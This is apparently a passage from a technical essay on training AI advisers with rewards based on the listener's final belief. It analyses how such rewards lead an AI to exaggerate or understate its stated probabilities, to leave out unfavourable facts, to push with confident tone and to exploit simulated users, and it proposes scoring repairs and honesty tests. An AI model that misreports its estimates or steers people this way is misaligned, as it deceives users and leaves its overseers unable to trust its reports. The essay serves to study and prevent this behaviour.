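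Srinivasan and colleagues can safely use the supervisor's previous report as each expert's baseline, because an expert who speaks only once cannot have influenced it. But in a conversation, the same AI may have produced the listener's previous belief.

A baseline recorded at the start of the scored conversation can also be too late. An AI that talks to the same person every day could mislead her on Monday about a question that the developer scores only on Tuesday. Her baseline on Tuesday morning would already include Monday's error. The safest baseline is a belief recorded before she has discussed the question with the AI.

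### What people state and what they believe

The developer scores the probability the listener states, which may differ from the one she acts on. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether a well-designed proper score leads people to state what they believe in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. They used the binarized scoring rule, a version of the Brier score that pays in chances of winning a prize. A participant who stated probability q won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happened and 1 − q² if it did not. Stating her true belief gives a participant the best overall chance of winning, whether or not she dislikes risk.

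In each of ten rounds, a computer selected a red or a blue urn. The researchers told participants the chance that it was red, such as 8 in 10, and asked them to report it, so the researchers knew what an honest answer would be. Everyone learned that accurate reports gave the best chance of winning. One group of 60 also saw exactly how each possible report would affect their chance of winning, while another group of 60 did not.

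| Share of reports | Saw the payoffs | Did not see them |
|---|---|---|
| False | 41.5% | 21.7% |
| False, when the true chance was not 50% | 52.8% | 20.3% |
| False and pulled towards 50%, when the true chance was not 50% | 28.3% | 5.8% |

Detailed information about the incentive therefore made people less honest. One reason may be that a small hedge barely lowers the overall chance of winning. If the true chance of red is 80%, stating 70% lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, but raises the chance of winning when the urn is blue from 36% to 51%. Some participants wrote that they liked stating 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of winning. In another group, which learned about the payoffs gradually from feedback, false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

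No adviser took part in this experiment, but an AI rewarded on stated beliefs would have a reason to compensate for such a pull. Suppose a listener who believes h states 0.8h + 0.1, which is 20% of the way from h towards 0.5. If the AI's estimate is 0.7, it earns the most when she states 0.7, which she does only if she believes 0.75. Her recorded excess loss is then zero, but the excess loss of the belief she acts on is 0.0025. If she had believed 0.7, she would have stated 0.66 and the AI would have earned slightly less.

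The distortion grows with confidence. When the AI's estimate is 0.9, it does best by making this listener certain. A 20% pull is reasonable, since Danz and colleagues estimate an average pull of 15% when the true chance was 30% or 70%, and 29% when it was 20% or 80%. With those two figures, the AI would leave the listener with a belief of 0.735 when its own estimate is 0.7, and 0.92 when its estimate is 0.8.

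These calculations assume that everyone shifts their reports a little toward 0.5. If four people in five state what they believe and the fifth always says 0.5, the average report is the same, but the AI has no reason to compensate. It can't improve the fifth person's score, and the others score best when they believe exactly 0.7. The experiment suggests a mixture, because when the true chance was not 50%, nearly half the reports were accurate even among people who saw the payoffs, and the inaccurate ones were off by varying amounts.

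A pull towards the centre can also hide differences between groups. Danz and colleagues asked people how likely they were to come first in a contest. Among people who did not see the payoffs, men rated their chances about 15 percentage points higher than did women who had performed equally well. Among people who saw the payoffs, the gap was about 4 points and not statistically significant. A designer who compares how an AI affects two groups could miss a real difference in the same way.

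Scoring every step creates another problem because listeners must answer the same question repeatedly. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a claim after each message from a language model. They warn that repeated questions can change how people behave and may encourage them to keep their answers stable. An AI could then move listeners' beliefs further than their answers show.

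### Wording that works only on simulated listeners

Asking people is slow and expensive, so developers often train an AI against a language model that simulates the listener. The AI may then learn wording that affects the simulated listener but has little effect, or a different effect, on people.

Moore and colleagues compared GPT-5's arguments with a "naive" persuader that only repeated that the claim was true or false. On a scale from 0 to 1, repetition moved a language model prompted to play the listener 0.076 further on average than the arguments did, so an AI trained against this listener would learn to repeat itself. In one conversation about internet censorship, repetition moved the listener by 0.89, while GPT-5's arguments moved it by less than 0.01.

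The researchers also built a simulated listener that keeps an explicit set of linked beliefs and updates them by rule. Repetition changed its beliefs less than arguments did. When they ranked the naive persuader alongside five recent language models, it came second with the ordinary simulated listener and last with the new one. They call this dependence on the choice of listener a warning against using simulated listeners as training objectives. Their evidence that the new listener behaves more like a person is less clear. A language model judged its conversations to be about as humanlike as real ones, but the new listener predicted actual people's beliefs only slightly better than the ordinary one did.

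*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared language models with people who had said what changed their minds. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and mark the replies that change it. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, one that had changed the poster's view and one that had not, and asked eight language models to judge each reply as though they were the poster. The models were wrong in 41% to 46% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

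The models' errors also differed in direction. GLM-4.7 mostly rejected arguments that had persuaded the poster, while Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite mostly accepted arguments that had not. An AI trained against GLM-4.7 would have a reason to exaggerate, and one trained against Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite would have a reason to understate its case, in both cases because of the model's errors rather than how people actually behave.

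Some cues worked differently on people and on the models. Replies that introduced new vocabulary were more likely to persuade people and less likely to persuade the models. Replies with words such as "we" and "our" were less likely to persuade the models, but these words had no reliable association with people's reactions. Confident words such as "certainly" had a small positive association with persuading people and none with persuading the models. This last difference could be especially harmful under a listener-score reward, because a simulated listener that does not respond to confident words gives the AI no reason to avoid them, even if they push people past the AI's estimate. These are correlations in debates about opinions, so they do not show how far a particular word would move someone's forecast.

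Training experiments show that an assistant's gains with a simulated user can disappear with real people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant, changing only the simulated user each copy practised with. One practised with a language model instructed to play a user, and its average reward with that simulated user rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when people compared it with the untrained assistant on writing tasks, they preferred it only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance.

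Another copy of the assistant was trained with a user simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages, and people preferred it to the untrained assistant 58.1% of the time. On a separate benchmark, using a larger fine-tuned simulator produced a better assistant, but using a larger role-playing model did not help significantly. The choice of human data seems to matter more here than the simulator's general ability.

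Testing against a second simulated listener can reveal some of what the first listener's score misses. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent's reward kept rising with the simulated user it trained against, but its performance in tests with GPT-4.1 as the user first improved and then declined as training continued. Making the training user's behaviour more varied reduced the problem. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that agents trained with a purpose-built simulated user did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, across all nine user models not used in training.

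Such a test can still miss errors that all the simulations share. Chen and colleagues found that language models agreed with one another much more than any of them agreed with people. All nine test users in *MIMESIS* were models, so success with them does not establish success with people.

None of these experiments rewarded an AI on a proper score of the listener's final probability. Band and colleagues' study is more encouraging because its simulated readers closely matched human readers, but finding a probability stated in a paragraph is easier to simulate than deciding whether an argument is convincing.

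### Is distortion acceptable if people end up right?

Suppose none of these problems arises. The listener really holds a belief of 0.7, her reasons are true, and the AI led her to that belief by saying 0.9. Her belief now matches that of the AI, the best-informed party in the conversation, and it is not obvious that anyone has been harmed.

An honest 0.7 would have left her at 0.6, too low to buy the cover she needed in the earlier insurance example. An AI that foresees this and still says 0.7 knowingly leaves her worse off. A defender can also argue that a number means whatever people take it to mean. If everyone who hears 0.9 ends up believing 0.7, then 0.9 is just how this AI expresses 0.7. The benefits can be real, since Vodrahalli and colleagues found that displays tuned to exaggerate confidence improved people's accuracy.

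The argument about meaning applies to a listener who knows how the AI uses its numbers, and the halfway listener doesn't know this. She thinks the AI believes 0.9, and she has decided to give that opinion half weight. By exaggerating, the AI gives its estimate full weight without her agreement. Her doubts about the AI may also be justified. If a better reading of the evidence supports only 0.6, an honest report of 0.7 would have brought her to 0.6, but the exaggerated report brings her to 0.7.

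The benefit also depends on the AI predicting her response correctly. Suppose it says 0.9 because it expects her to move halfway. This leaves her closer to 0.7 than an honest report would only if her actual weight on advice is below two-thirds. If her weight is 0.8, she ends at 0.82 instead of the 0.66 an honest report would produce, and her excess loss is nine times as large. As people come to trust the AI, honest reports leave them with more accurate beliefs, while exaggerated ones make them overshoot. Distortion is therefore easier to defend in an instrument fitted to one person and one task, such as the spacecraft tilt indicator of Reddy and colleagues, than in a general adviser that talks to strangers.

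Even when a prediction about one belief is correct, the listener's other beliefs still matter. Moore and colleagues built their simulated listener on the idea that beliefs support one another, so someone who decides that short videos reduce attention spans is readier to believe that social media make people stupid. Their 27 such models average 3.45 supporting beliefs each. An exaggerated forecast gives the listener at least one false belief, about how confident the AI is. If she then asks a second AI, which honestly says 0.7, she will think the two AIs disagree, although both estimate 0.7.

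She may also discover that the AI says 0.9 when it believes 0.7. She could then learn to translate its numbers, but she could also lose trust in it. Suppose her weight on its advice falls from 0.5 to 0.2. An honest 0.7 would then move her only to 0.54, and even a claim of certainty would move her only to 0.6, the same place an honest 0.7 would have moved her before she lost trust. A developer who scores each conversation separately leaves this loss of trust out of the AI's reward.

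## Choosing a repair and testing the trained system

A designer who wants honest reports can change the AI's reward, change whose belief determines it, or help people interpret the AI's reports correctly. The table compares six repairs. Each leaves some distortion in place, so the designer also has to test what the trained system learned.

| Repair | What it restores | What it costs | What distortion remains |
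|---|---|---|---|
| Score the AI's own report and use listeners' scores only for evaluation | Honest numbers | The AI earns nothing for being understood | People still misread honest numbers |
| Score both the report and the listener | Nearly honest numbers, if the listener's score has a small weight | A weak incentive to be clear, if that weight is small | Slight exaggeration in the number, and possibly more in the tone |
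| Score the AI's number first, then reward wording that conveys it | Honest numbers in clear language | Two stages of training, with readers for the second | People may understand the number and still discount it |
| Score a reader who adopts whatever the AI reports | Honest numbers | The score no longer measures ordinary people | Ordinary people still discount the report |
| Correct people's misreading openly | Better beliefs after honest reports | People's time and effort | The correction will not fit everyone |
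| Check whether the AI's claims are true | Fewer false reasons | A checker who can find out the facts | Omission and overstated confidence |

### Scoring the AI's own report

Rewarding the AI on its own proper score makes honesty optimal again, and training this way can work well. In the forecasting experiment by Turtel and colleagues, training on the log score cut the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from 0.110 to 0.043.

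Even with a proper score, the training algorithm can distort the incentive. Many algorithms sample several answers to the same question, compare their rewards and divide the differences by the standard deviation of the rewards. Turtel and colleagues left out this division because it makes the strength of the learning signal depend on which forecasts happen to be sampled.

A calculation derived here shows how much harm the division can do. Suppose a group of forecasts is close to 0.7 for events whose true probability is 0.7. Under the Brier score, raising a forecast slightly gains reward at a rate of 0.6 if the event happens and loses it at a rate of 1.4 if it does not. These balance on average, since 0.7 × 0.6 equals 0.3 × 1.4. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two rates equal in size. Because the event happens in 70% of cases, the gains then outweigh the losses, and training pushes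 the forecast towards 1.

Turtel and colleagues limited extreme scores by treating any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 and any above 0.999 as 0.999. This is much safer than capping the log loss at a low value, because reporting an estimate honestly is still the only way to get the best expected score whenever the estimate is between those limits.

The main drawback of an own-score reward is that an AI can bury its forecast in the fourth paragraph without losing any reward. The developer can detect this problem by collecting listeners' scores during evaluation. Wu similarly uses proper scores to understand why people who have AI help perform less well than they could.

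Evaluation can restore the incentive to misreport if it decides which model the developer releases. Suppose a developer trains fifty versions and releases the one with the best listener scores. Among versions with equally good estimates, the halfway listener scores best with one that happens to overstate them. The developer can avoid this by using listener scores to find and fix misunderstandings, and by choosing only among versions that pass the honesty tests below.

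### Mixing the two scores

A developer who wants to reward clarity during training could add the listener's score to the AI's own, with a weight of k. The result below is derived here for the Brier score. Leaving out the loss that nobody can avoid, the AI minimises

(r − p)² + k(b − p)².

For a listener who moves a share w of the way from q to the report, b = q + w(r − q). Setting the slope with respect to r to zero gives

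(r − p) + kw[q + w(r − q) − p] = 0,

and therefore

r − q = (p − q)(1 + kw)/(1 + kw²).

The table applies this to the halfway listener, with w = 0.5, q = 0.5 and p = 0.7.

| Weight on the listener's score (k) | Best report | Listener's final belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.600 |
| 0.1 | 0.705 | 0.602 |
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.620 |
| 10 | 0.843 | 0.671 |
| Listener's score only | 0.900 | 0.700 |

Mixing shrinks the exaggeration, but no positive k removes it when w is between 0 and 1. If the listener overreacts (w above 1), the same formula gives a report that is too close to the base rate. If listeners have different weights that do not depend on the report, the formula uses the averages of w and w² across listeners.

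A small k looks pointless in the table, since it barely moves the listener. Its value lies in what else the AI can do to help her. Suppose a clearer explanation would raise her weight on the AI's advice from 0.5 to 0.8. With an honest report of 0.7, her excess loss would fall from 0.01 to 0.0016, which is worth 0.0084k to the AI. The most it can gain by exaggerating to the original listener is

k²w²(1 − w)²(p − q)²/(1 + kw²).

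Reducing k weakens the incentive to exaggerate much faster than the incentive to be clear. When k falls from 1 to 0.1, the gain from clarity falls from 0.0084 to 0.00084, while the gain from exaggeration falls from 0.002 to 0.000024. If the AI earns only the listener's score, it can report 0.9 and leave her at exactly 0.7, and it then gains nothing from explaining itself better.

The drawback is that a reward of 0.00084 is tiny compared with the variation in the Brier loss, which is either 0.09 or 0.49 on a single forecast of 0.7. A developer would therefore need a great many examples for the AI to learn that clarity increases its reward.

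Mixing removes the distortion at only some estimates for the listener who adopts reports of 0.8 or more and otherwise stays at 0.5. With k at 0.1, the lowest estimate that the AI reports as 0.8 rises from 0.65 to about 0.73. The AI still reports an estimate of 0.79 as 0.8, because this small change barely lowers its own expected score and greatly improves the listener's.

A more serious problem is that the AI's own score depends only on the probability it states. The AI can honestly state 0.7, receive its full score for that, and use a confident tone to move the listener further. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes explicit markers of confidence, such as "I'm not sure", from implicit ones, such as added detail or a claim of expertise. Under a mixed reward, the AI can still exaggerate through implicit markers, and a designer who checks only the stated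 probabilities will miss it.

The closest published theory, in *Truth and Deception* (2026), models a sender who benefits from raising the receiver's belief and is penalized for misreporting. If language could perfectly express what the sender knows, a large enough penalty would make the sender report it almost exactly. When language is imperfect, a larger penalty reduces the bias in the reports but makes the sender pass on more of the noise in the language. An AI restricted to a few standard phrases would face a similar trade-off, because a strong penalty for departing from those phrases would make it use them even when they fit its estimate badly.

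### Rewarding wording that conveys a fixed number

Separating the forecast from its presentation avoids rewarding the AI for changing the forecast. In the first stage, the developer rewards the AI on the score of its own forecast, r, and then holds r fixed. In the second, the AI writes an explanation, and a reader answers the question "What probability does the AI give this event?" If her answer is m, the AI's reward for the explanation is −(m − r)².

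The reader is asked for the AI's probability, so her doubts about it do not affect the reward. The halfway listener can read "about 70%", correctly answer 0.7 and still believe 0.6 herself, and the AI earns the full reward. If the AI had written "probably" and she had answered 0.6, it would have lost 0.01.

The reward for wording must not influence the forecast probability. Readers may agree closely on what "certain" means but disagree widely about "quite likely", so an AI that could raise its wording reward by changing its forecast would have a reason to choose a probability that is easy to put into words. Taking the probability from a frozen copy of the model removes this incentive.

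This two-stage scheme is a proposal, but part of it resembles a method tested on small open models by Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*. For each of 5,654 questions, they sampled ten answers and estimated the model's confidence in an answer from how rarely the others contradicted it. They then added a phrase matching that confidence, such as "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70, and trained the model to produce the answers with these phrases included. They matched phrases to confidence levels using research on how people interpret such phrases, so no reader took part in training.

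Their measure of faithfulness is 1 when the wording matches the model's confidence exactly and 0.5 when the two are unrelated. The largest model, OLMo2 13B, scored 0.52 before training, 0.58 when the researchers simply asked it to express uncertainty, and 0.78 after training. The improvement carried over to two other sets of questions, and accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) explains that faithfulness in this sense requires the wording to match the model's internal state, not the outside world. A faithful model that gives the same wrong answer ten times will say it is certain, so the developer also needs the proper score in the first stage. Faithful answers can also be unhelpful. For example, when asked who directed a film, the trained model replied that it was unlikely to be Bryan Elsley.

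Phrases also lose precision. A reader who takes "likely" to mean the middle of its range will infer 0.625 when the model's confidence is 0.70. Stating the number in the text avoids this error, at least for readers who notice the number.

### Changing the reader or helping people directly

A developer can keep the listener-score reward and make the scored reader adopt every report, which satisfies the identity test. Band and colleagues came close to this by telling readers to ignore what they already knew. If the AI communicates only a number, the reward is equivalent to scoring the AI's own report. If the AI writes prose, the reward also encourages it to make its probabilities easy to find. But the score now measures the forecasts of a reader who follows instructions. An ordinary listener who starts at 0.5 and moves halfway toward each report will still end at 0.6 after hearing 0.7.

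The developer can instead leave the AI's report unchanged and tell users how people tend to misread it. For example, a display could show "The AI's estimate is 70%" and add that people who see this figure usually act as though it were 60%. This uses the same knowledge of how people respond as Vodrahalli and colleagues' tuned display, but doesn't hide the AI's estimate. The developer would have to measure people's responses again with the note in place, because some people might overcorrect.

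People may also reject what the display shows about them. Ma and colleagues describe an earlier interface that estimated how likely the user was to be right in each case and adapted to that estimate. Some users doubted the estimate, which made the interface less effective.

Training is another way to change how people respond. Ma and colleagues compared three exercises for people who misjudge their own reliability: considering why the opposite answer might be right, treating the judgement as a bet, and getting feedback on how well past confidence had matched accuracy. In a study without AI advice, considering the opposite and getting feedback both brought self-confidence closer to accuracy. Participants found considering the opposite more mentally demanding and liked it less, so feedback looks like the better starting point. If such training raised the halfway listener's weight on good advice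 to 0.8, an honest report of 0.7 would leave her at 0.66. The training could also make her trust bad advice too much, and people in Ma and colleagues' final study accepted bad advice as often as before.

### Checking the truth of claims

None of the rewards above ensures that the AI's reasons are true, so the developer may also penalise false statements. *Verification Required* (2026) suggests that the AI might then become selective about which facts it reveals. Its experiments compare the same pair of language models, one trying to persuade the other, under different rules about the credibility of claims. Under the strict disclosure rule, the persuading model fabricated much less but began to reveal only favourable facts.

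An AI rewarded on its listener's score could do the same. If the commuter tends to underestimate the chance of a late train, the AI can push the estimate up by leaving out that the line has run on time all week, though it can't invent a strike. A fact-checker will also struggle with "I think there is a 90% chance", because its truth depends on the AI's estimate and not on the railway.

For an AI that advises the public, the safest combination is probably to score the number it reports, reward wording that conveys that number, check its factual claims, and use listeners' scores only for evaluation. A mixed reward makes more sense where clear communication matters a great deal and the developer can test for exaggeration in both numbers and tone.

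### Comparing private and public forecasts

The most direct test is to ask the AI for its probability privately and compare the log-odds of that answer with the log-odds of what it tells a listener. If an AI gives 0.7 in private and tells the listener 0.9, the log-odds are 0.85 and 2.20, and dividing the second by the first gives a ratio of about 2.6. A ratio above 1 indicates exaggeration, and one between 0 and 1 indicates that the AI moved its stated probability towards even odds.

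That ratio can mislead when the base rate is not 0.5. The AI that faced an overreacting listener reported 0.18 when its private forecast was 0.3 and the base rate was 0.1. Its ratio is 1.8, which looks like exaggeration, although the AI had moved its report toward the base rate. Subtracting the base rate's log-odds from those of both the report and the forecast gives a ratio of 0.5, which shows that the AI conveyed half the strength of its evidence. The first ratio becomes unstable when the private forecast is close to 0.5, and the second when it is close to the base rate.

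Plotting public forecasts against private ones for many questions gives more information, because different incentives produce different patterns. An AI trained on the halfway listener reports 2p − 0.5 over the middle of the range, which is a line with a slope of 2. An AI trained with the bonus for confident customers described earlier reports 0.05 above every estimate, so the line has a slope of 1 and is shifted upwards.

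Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, used this method on language models told to pursue a biased goal. Each model saw a number between 0 and 1 and advised a receiver, and its instructions gave it a higher payoff if the receiver's choice exceeded the true number by a fixed amount, the bias. The models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, mostly reported the true number plus the bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of this sum, and the fitted slope was almost exactly 1.

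The study also shows that software can easily misread a forecast. Some prompts led the models to state ranges, and the planned analysis read "Interval 7" as the number 7 and a range from 0.51 to 0.74 as 0.51. GPT-5.5 had correctly divided the scale into seven ranges, but the analysis counted two. A developer should read a sample of messages before trusting an automatic comparison.

In that experiment, the researchers knew what the AI should believe because they had told it. A developer can add similar control questions, for example about a ball drawn from an urn with 70 red balls out of 100. If the AI tells a listener that the chance of red is 90%, the developer can tell that it is misreporting without asking for its private view. The AI may treat such an artificial question differently from a real one, so passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it.

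For real questions, the way the developer asks can change the private answer. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes that models asked for a single probability tend to answer near 0 or 1. Asking for several possible answers, each with a probability, has reduced the error for some models. The developer should also ask the private question with the same documents and conversation that the AI had when it spoke to the listener, because reading and discussion can change a model's stated beliefs, as *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) describes.

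*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a useful procedure for factual claims. The researchers gave a model a reason to state something false, then asked about the same fact neutrally three times. For yes-or-no facts, they added two indirect questions. If the neutral answers were inconsistent, they recorded the model as having no belief on the matter and did not count its statement as a lie. Among ten models available in early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% to 63.0%. The researchers also avoided prompts that offered new evidence, since a model could reasonably change its mind after reading them. A test of listener-score training needs to avoid such prompts too.

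### Can a private forecast be trusted?

The weakest point of all these comparisons is their assumption that the private forecast is close to the AI's real estimate. Some models hardly vary the confidence they state. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), conversational models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked simply for a percentage, although their internal activity carried better information.

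Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared a model's stated confidence with the probability it internally assigned to its chosen answer. Across 30 open models and eight classification tasks, the average correlation between the two on individual questions was only 0.135. Adding approval or criticism to the prompt could raise a model's stated confidence without bringing it closer to the internal probability. They warn that the internal probabilities can be badly calibrated too, so a developer can't simply treat them as the true estimate.

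The AI may not have a single private estimate. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) discusses evidence that models give mutually exclusive events probabilities that add up to more than 1. If an AI privately gives 0.7 to rain and 0.5 to no rain, its probability of rain could be taken as 0.7, as 0.5 (1 minus its probability of no rain), or as something in between. Asking about both outcomes at least shows the developer how uncertain the comparison is.

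A better check is whether the private forecast explains what the AI does. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of disease. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to diagnose the disease, rule it out or decline to decide. If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about the disease, then among patients given the same probability, the model's choice should not help predict who is ill. If patients rated at 0.3 turn out to be ill more often when the model diagnoses the disease, its choice reflects information that the stated probability left out.

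All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed this test, but the amount of missing information varied. Adding the model's choice reduced prediction error by an average of 5% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning and 15% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. The stronger models' private forecasts were therefore useful but incomplete. Yamin and colleagues also caution that a capable model could pass the test while deliberately misreporting.

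Listener-score training may also teach the AI that "0.9" is simply how one expresses an estimate of 0.7, so that it uses the same number in private. The ratio would then be 1, and the test would not detect the exaggeration. Comparing the AI's answers with those of a copy saved before training can reveal the change, although some of the difference may come from better estimates. Rewarding the private forecasts on their own proper score throughout training also helps, because it gives the AI a reason to keep them honest.

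### Describing the listener differently

A developer can test the AI without private forecasts by asking it the same question for two different listeners. The developer tells the AI in one prompt that the listener usually follows forecasts closely, and in the other that she usually discounts them. An honest AI with an estimate of 0.7 reports 0.7 to both. An AI that has learned to compensate might report 0.75 to a listener who gives forecasts a weight of 0.8, and 0.9 to one who gives them a weight of 0.5.

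The descriptions must not contain evidence about the event. If one says the listener is a meteorologist who doubts it will rain, the AI has a good reason to lower its forecast. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) describes an audit of this type. Researchers asked models the same factual questions about political candidates while varying the prompt, to see whether the answers depended on what the model assumed about the user's beliefs.

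Recent evidence from strong models is mildly reassuring. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, questions in which the user endorsed a wrong answer. They told each model either that the user would see its reply or that only an independent grader would. The user's claim moved the models towards the wrong answer by about the same amount in both cases. The researchers checked separately that the models understood who would see the reply, because otherwise the similar results would have meant little.

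These models had not been trained on a listener's score, so the result does not predict what such training would do. It does show that an AI can repeat a listener's mistake because it treats her claim as evidence, without any wish to please her. A test that changes both her stated beliefs and her trust could not separate these two reasons for repeating the mistake.

Other models do change their answers for different users. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) asked six models the same questions about quitting smoking on behalf of twelve invented users who differed in age and expertise. A short instruction to include certain facts made each model's answers more alike across users, but it also reduced the total number of facts in Grok 4.3's answers. The study also notes that some differences are right, since doctors do not recommend prescription drugs to help minors quit.

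Training a model to ignore its audience could also make it ignore useful information. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a more credible source, the rates rose to 27% and 98%, so Opus 5 usually rejected good evidence as well as users' suggestions.

An AI can pass this test and still exaggerate to everyone. If its training never included descriptions of the listener, it will have learned one compromise for the whole audience and will use it whatever the prompt says about the listener.

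### Counting how often events happen

Comparing the AI's forecasts with outcomes can reveal exaggeration that is the same for every listener. If the AI is honest and its estimates are sound, events it calls 90% likely should happen about 90% of the time. For the AI trained on the halfway listener, they happen 70% of the time. A hundred such events are enough to detect this 20-point gap, since chance would typically move the observed frequency by only about 3 points. Detecting a 2-point gap takes about 900 events.

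An honest but overconfident AI would fail in the same way, so the result is most useful alongside the private forecast.

| Private forecast | Forecast told to the listener | How often the events happen | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 70% | The AI exaggerates to the listener |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 70% | The AI is overconfident, or also exaggerates in private |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 70% | The private question draws out inflated answers |
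| 0.7 | 0.7 | 70% | The numbers show no distortion |

An AI that always forecasts the base rate will pass this test, a weakness that Band and colleagues guarded against. The developer therefore also needs to check how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. A model that does better on one check may do worse on the other. In Turtel and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on the log score was better calibrated, while the one trained on the Brier score was slightly better at ranking events by likelihood.

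Opposite distortions can also cancel out in an average. Suppose that half of the AI's reports of 0.8 exaggerate a probability of 0.7 to sceptical listeners, and the other half understate a probability of 0.9 to listeners who overreact. Events it calls 80% likely will then happen 80% of the time, although every report was false. Counting separately for each type of listener would show frequencies of 70% and 90%.

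### Asking about beliefs that earned no reward

An AI can give false reasons for a correct number, so the developer should ask listeners about matters that the reward left out. For example, the developer would ask the commuter about the chance of a strike as well as a late train. The developer can compare her answer with the outcome or, before it is known, with the AI's private forecast. A control group that hears from an AI trained only on its own score helps to separate mistaken beliefs caused by the AI being tested from those people already held.

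One question should be what probability the listener thinks the AI gives the event. If the AI privately forecasts 0.7 but tells her 0.9, and she settles on 0.7 herself, her own forecast may be perfect. But she will answer 0.9, which reveals that she is wrong about the AI's forecast, an error her score cannot show.

To check for omissions, the developer can ask the AI privately for the strongest facts on each side, then see which of them reached the listener. If the AI lists four facts for a claim and four against, but tells sceptical listeners only the four in favour, it is steering them with true statements. The lie count used by Ren and colleagues would miss this because it covers only false statements.

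The developer can ask about only a few of the beliefs that a conversation might change, and asking may prompt people to form a view they did not have. Basing the questions on what the AI said is a good way to find the most likely errors. The questions should also change between rounds of testing. If the developer trains the AI to do well on a fixed list of questions, the beliefs they measure become part of the reward, and the AI can still influence the listener through beliefs the list does not cover.
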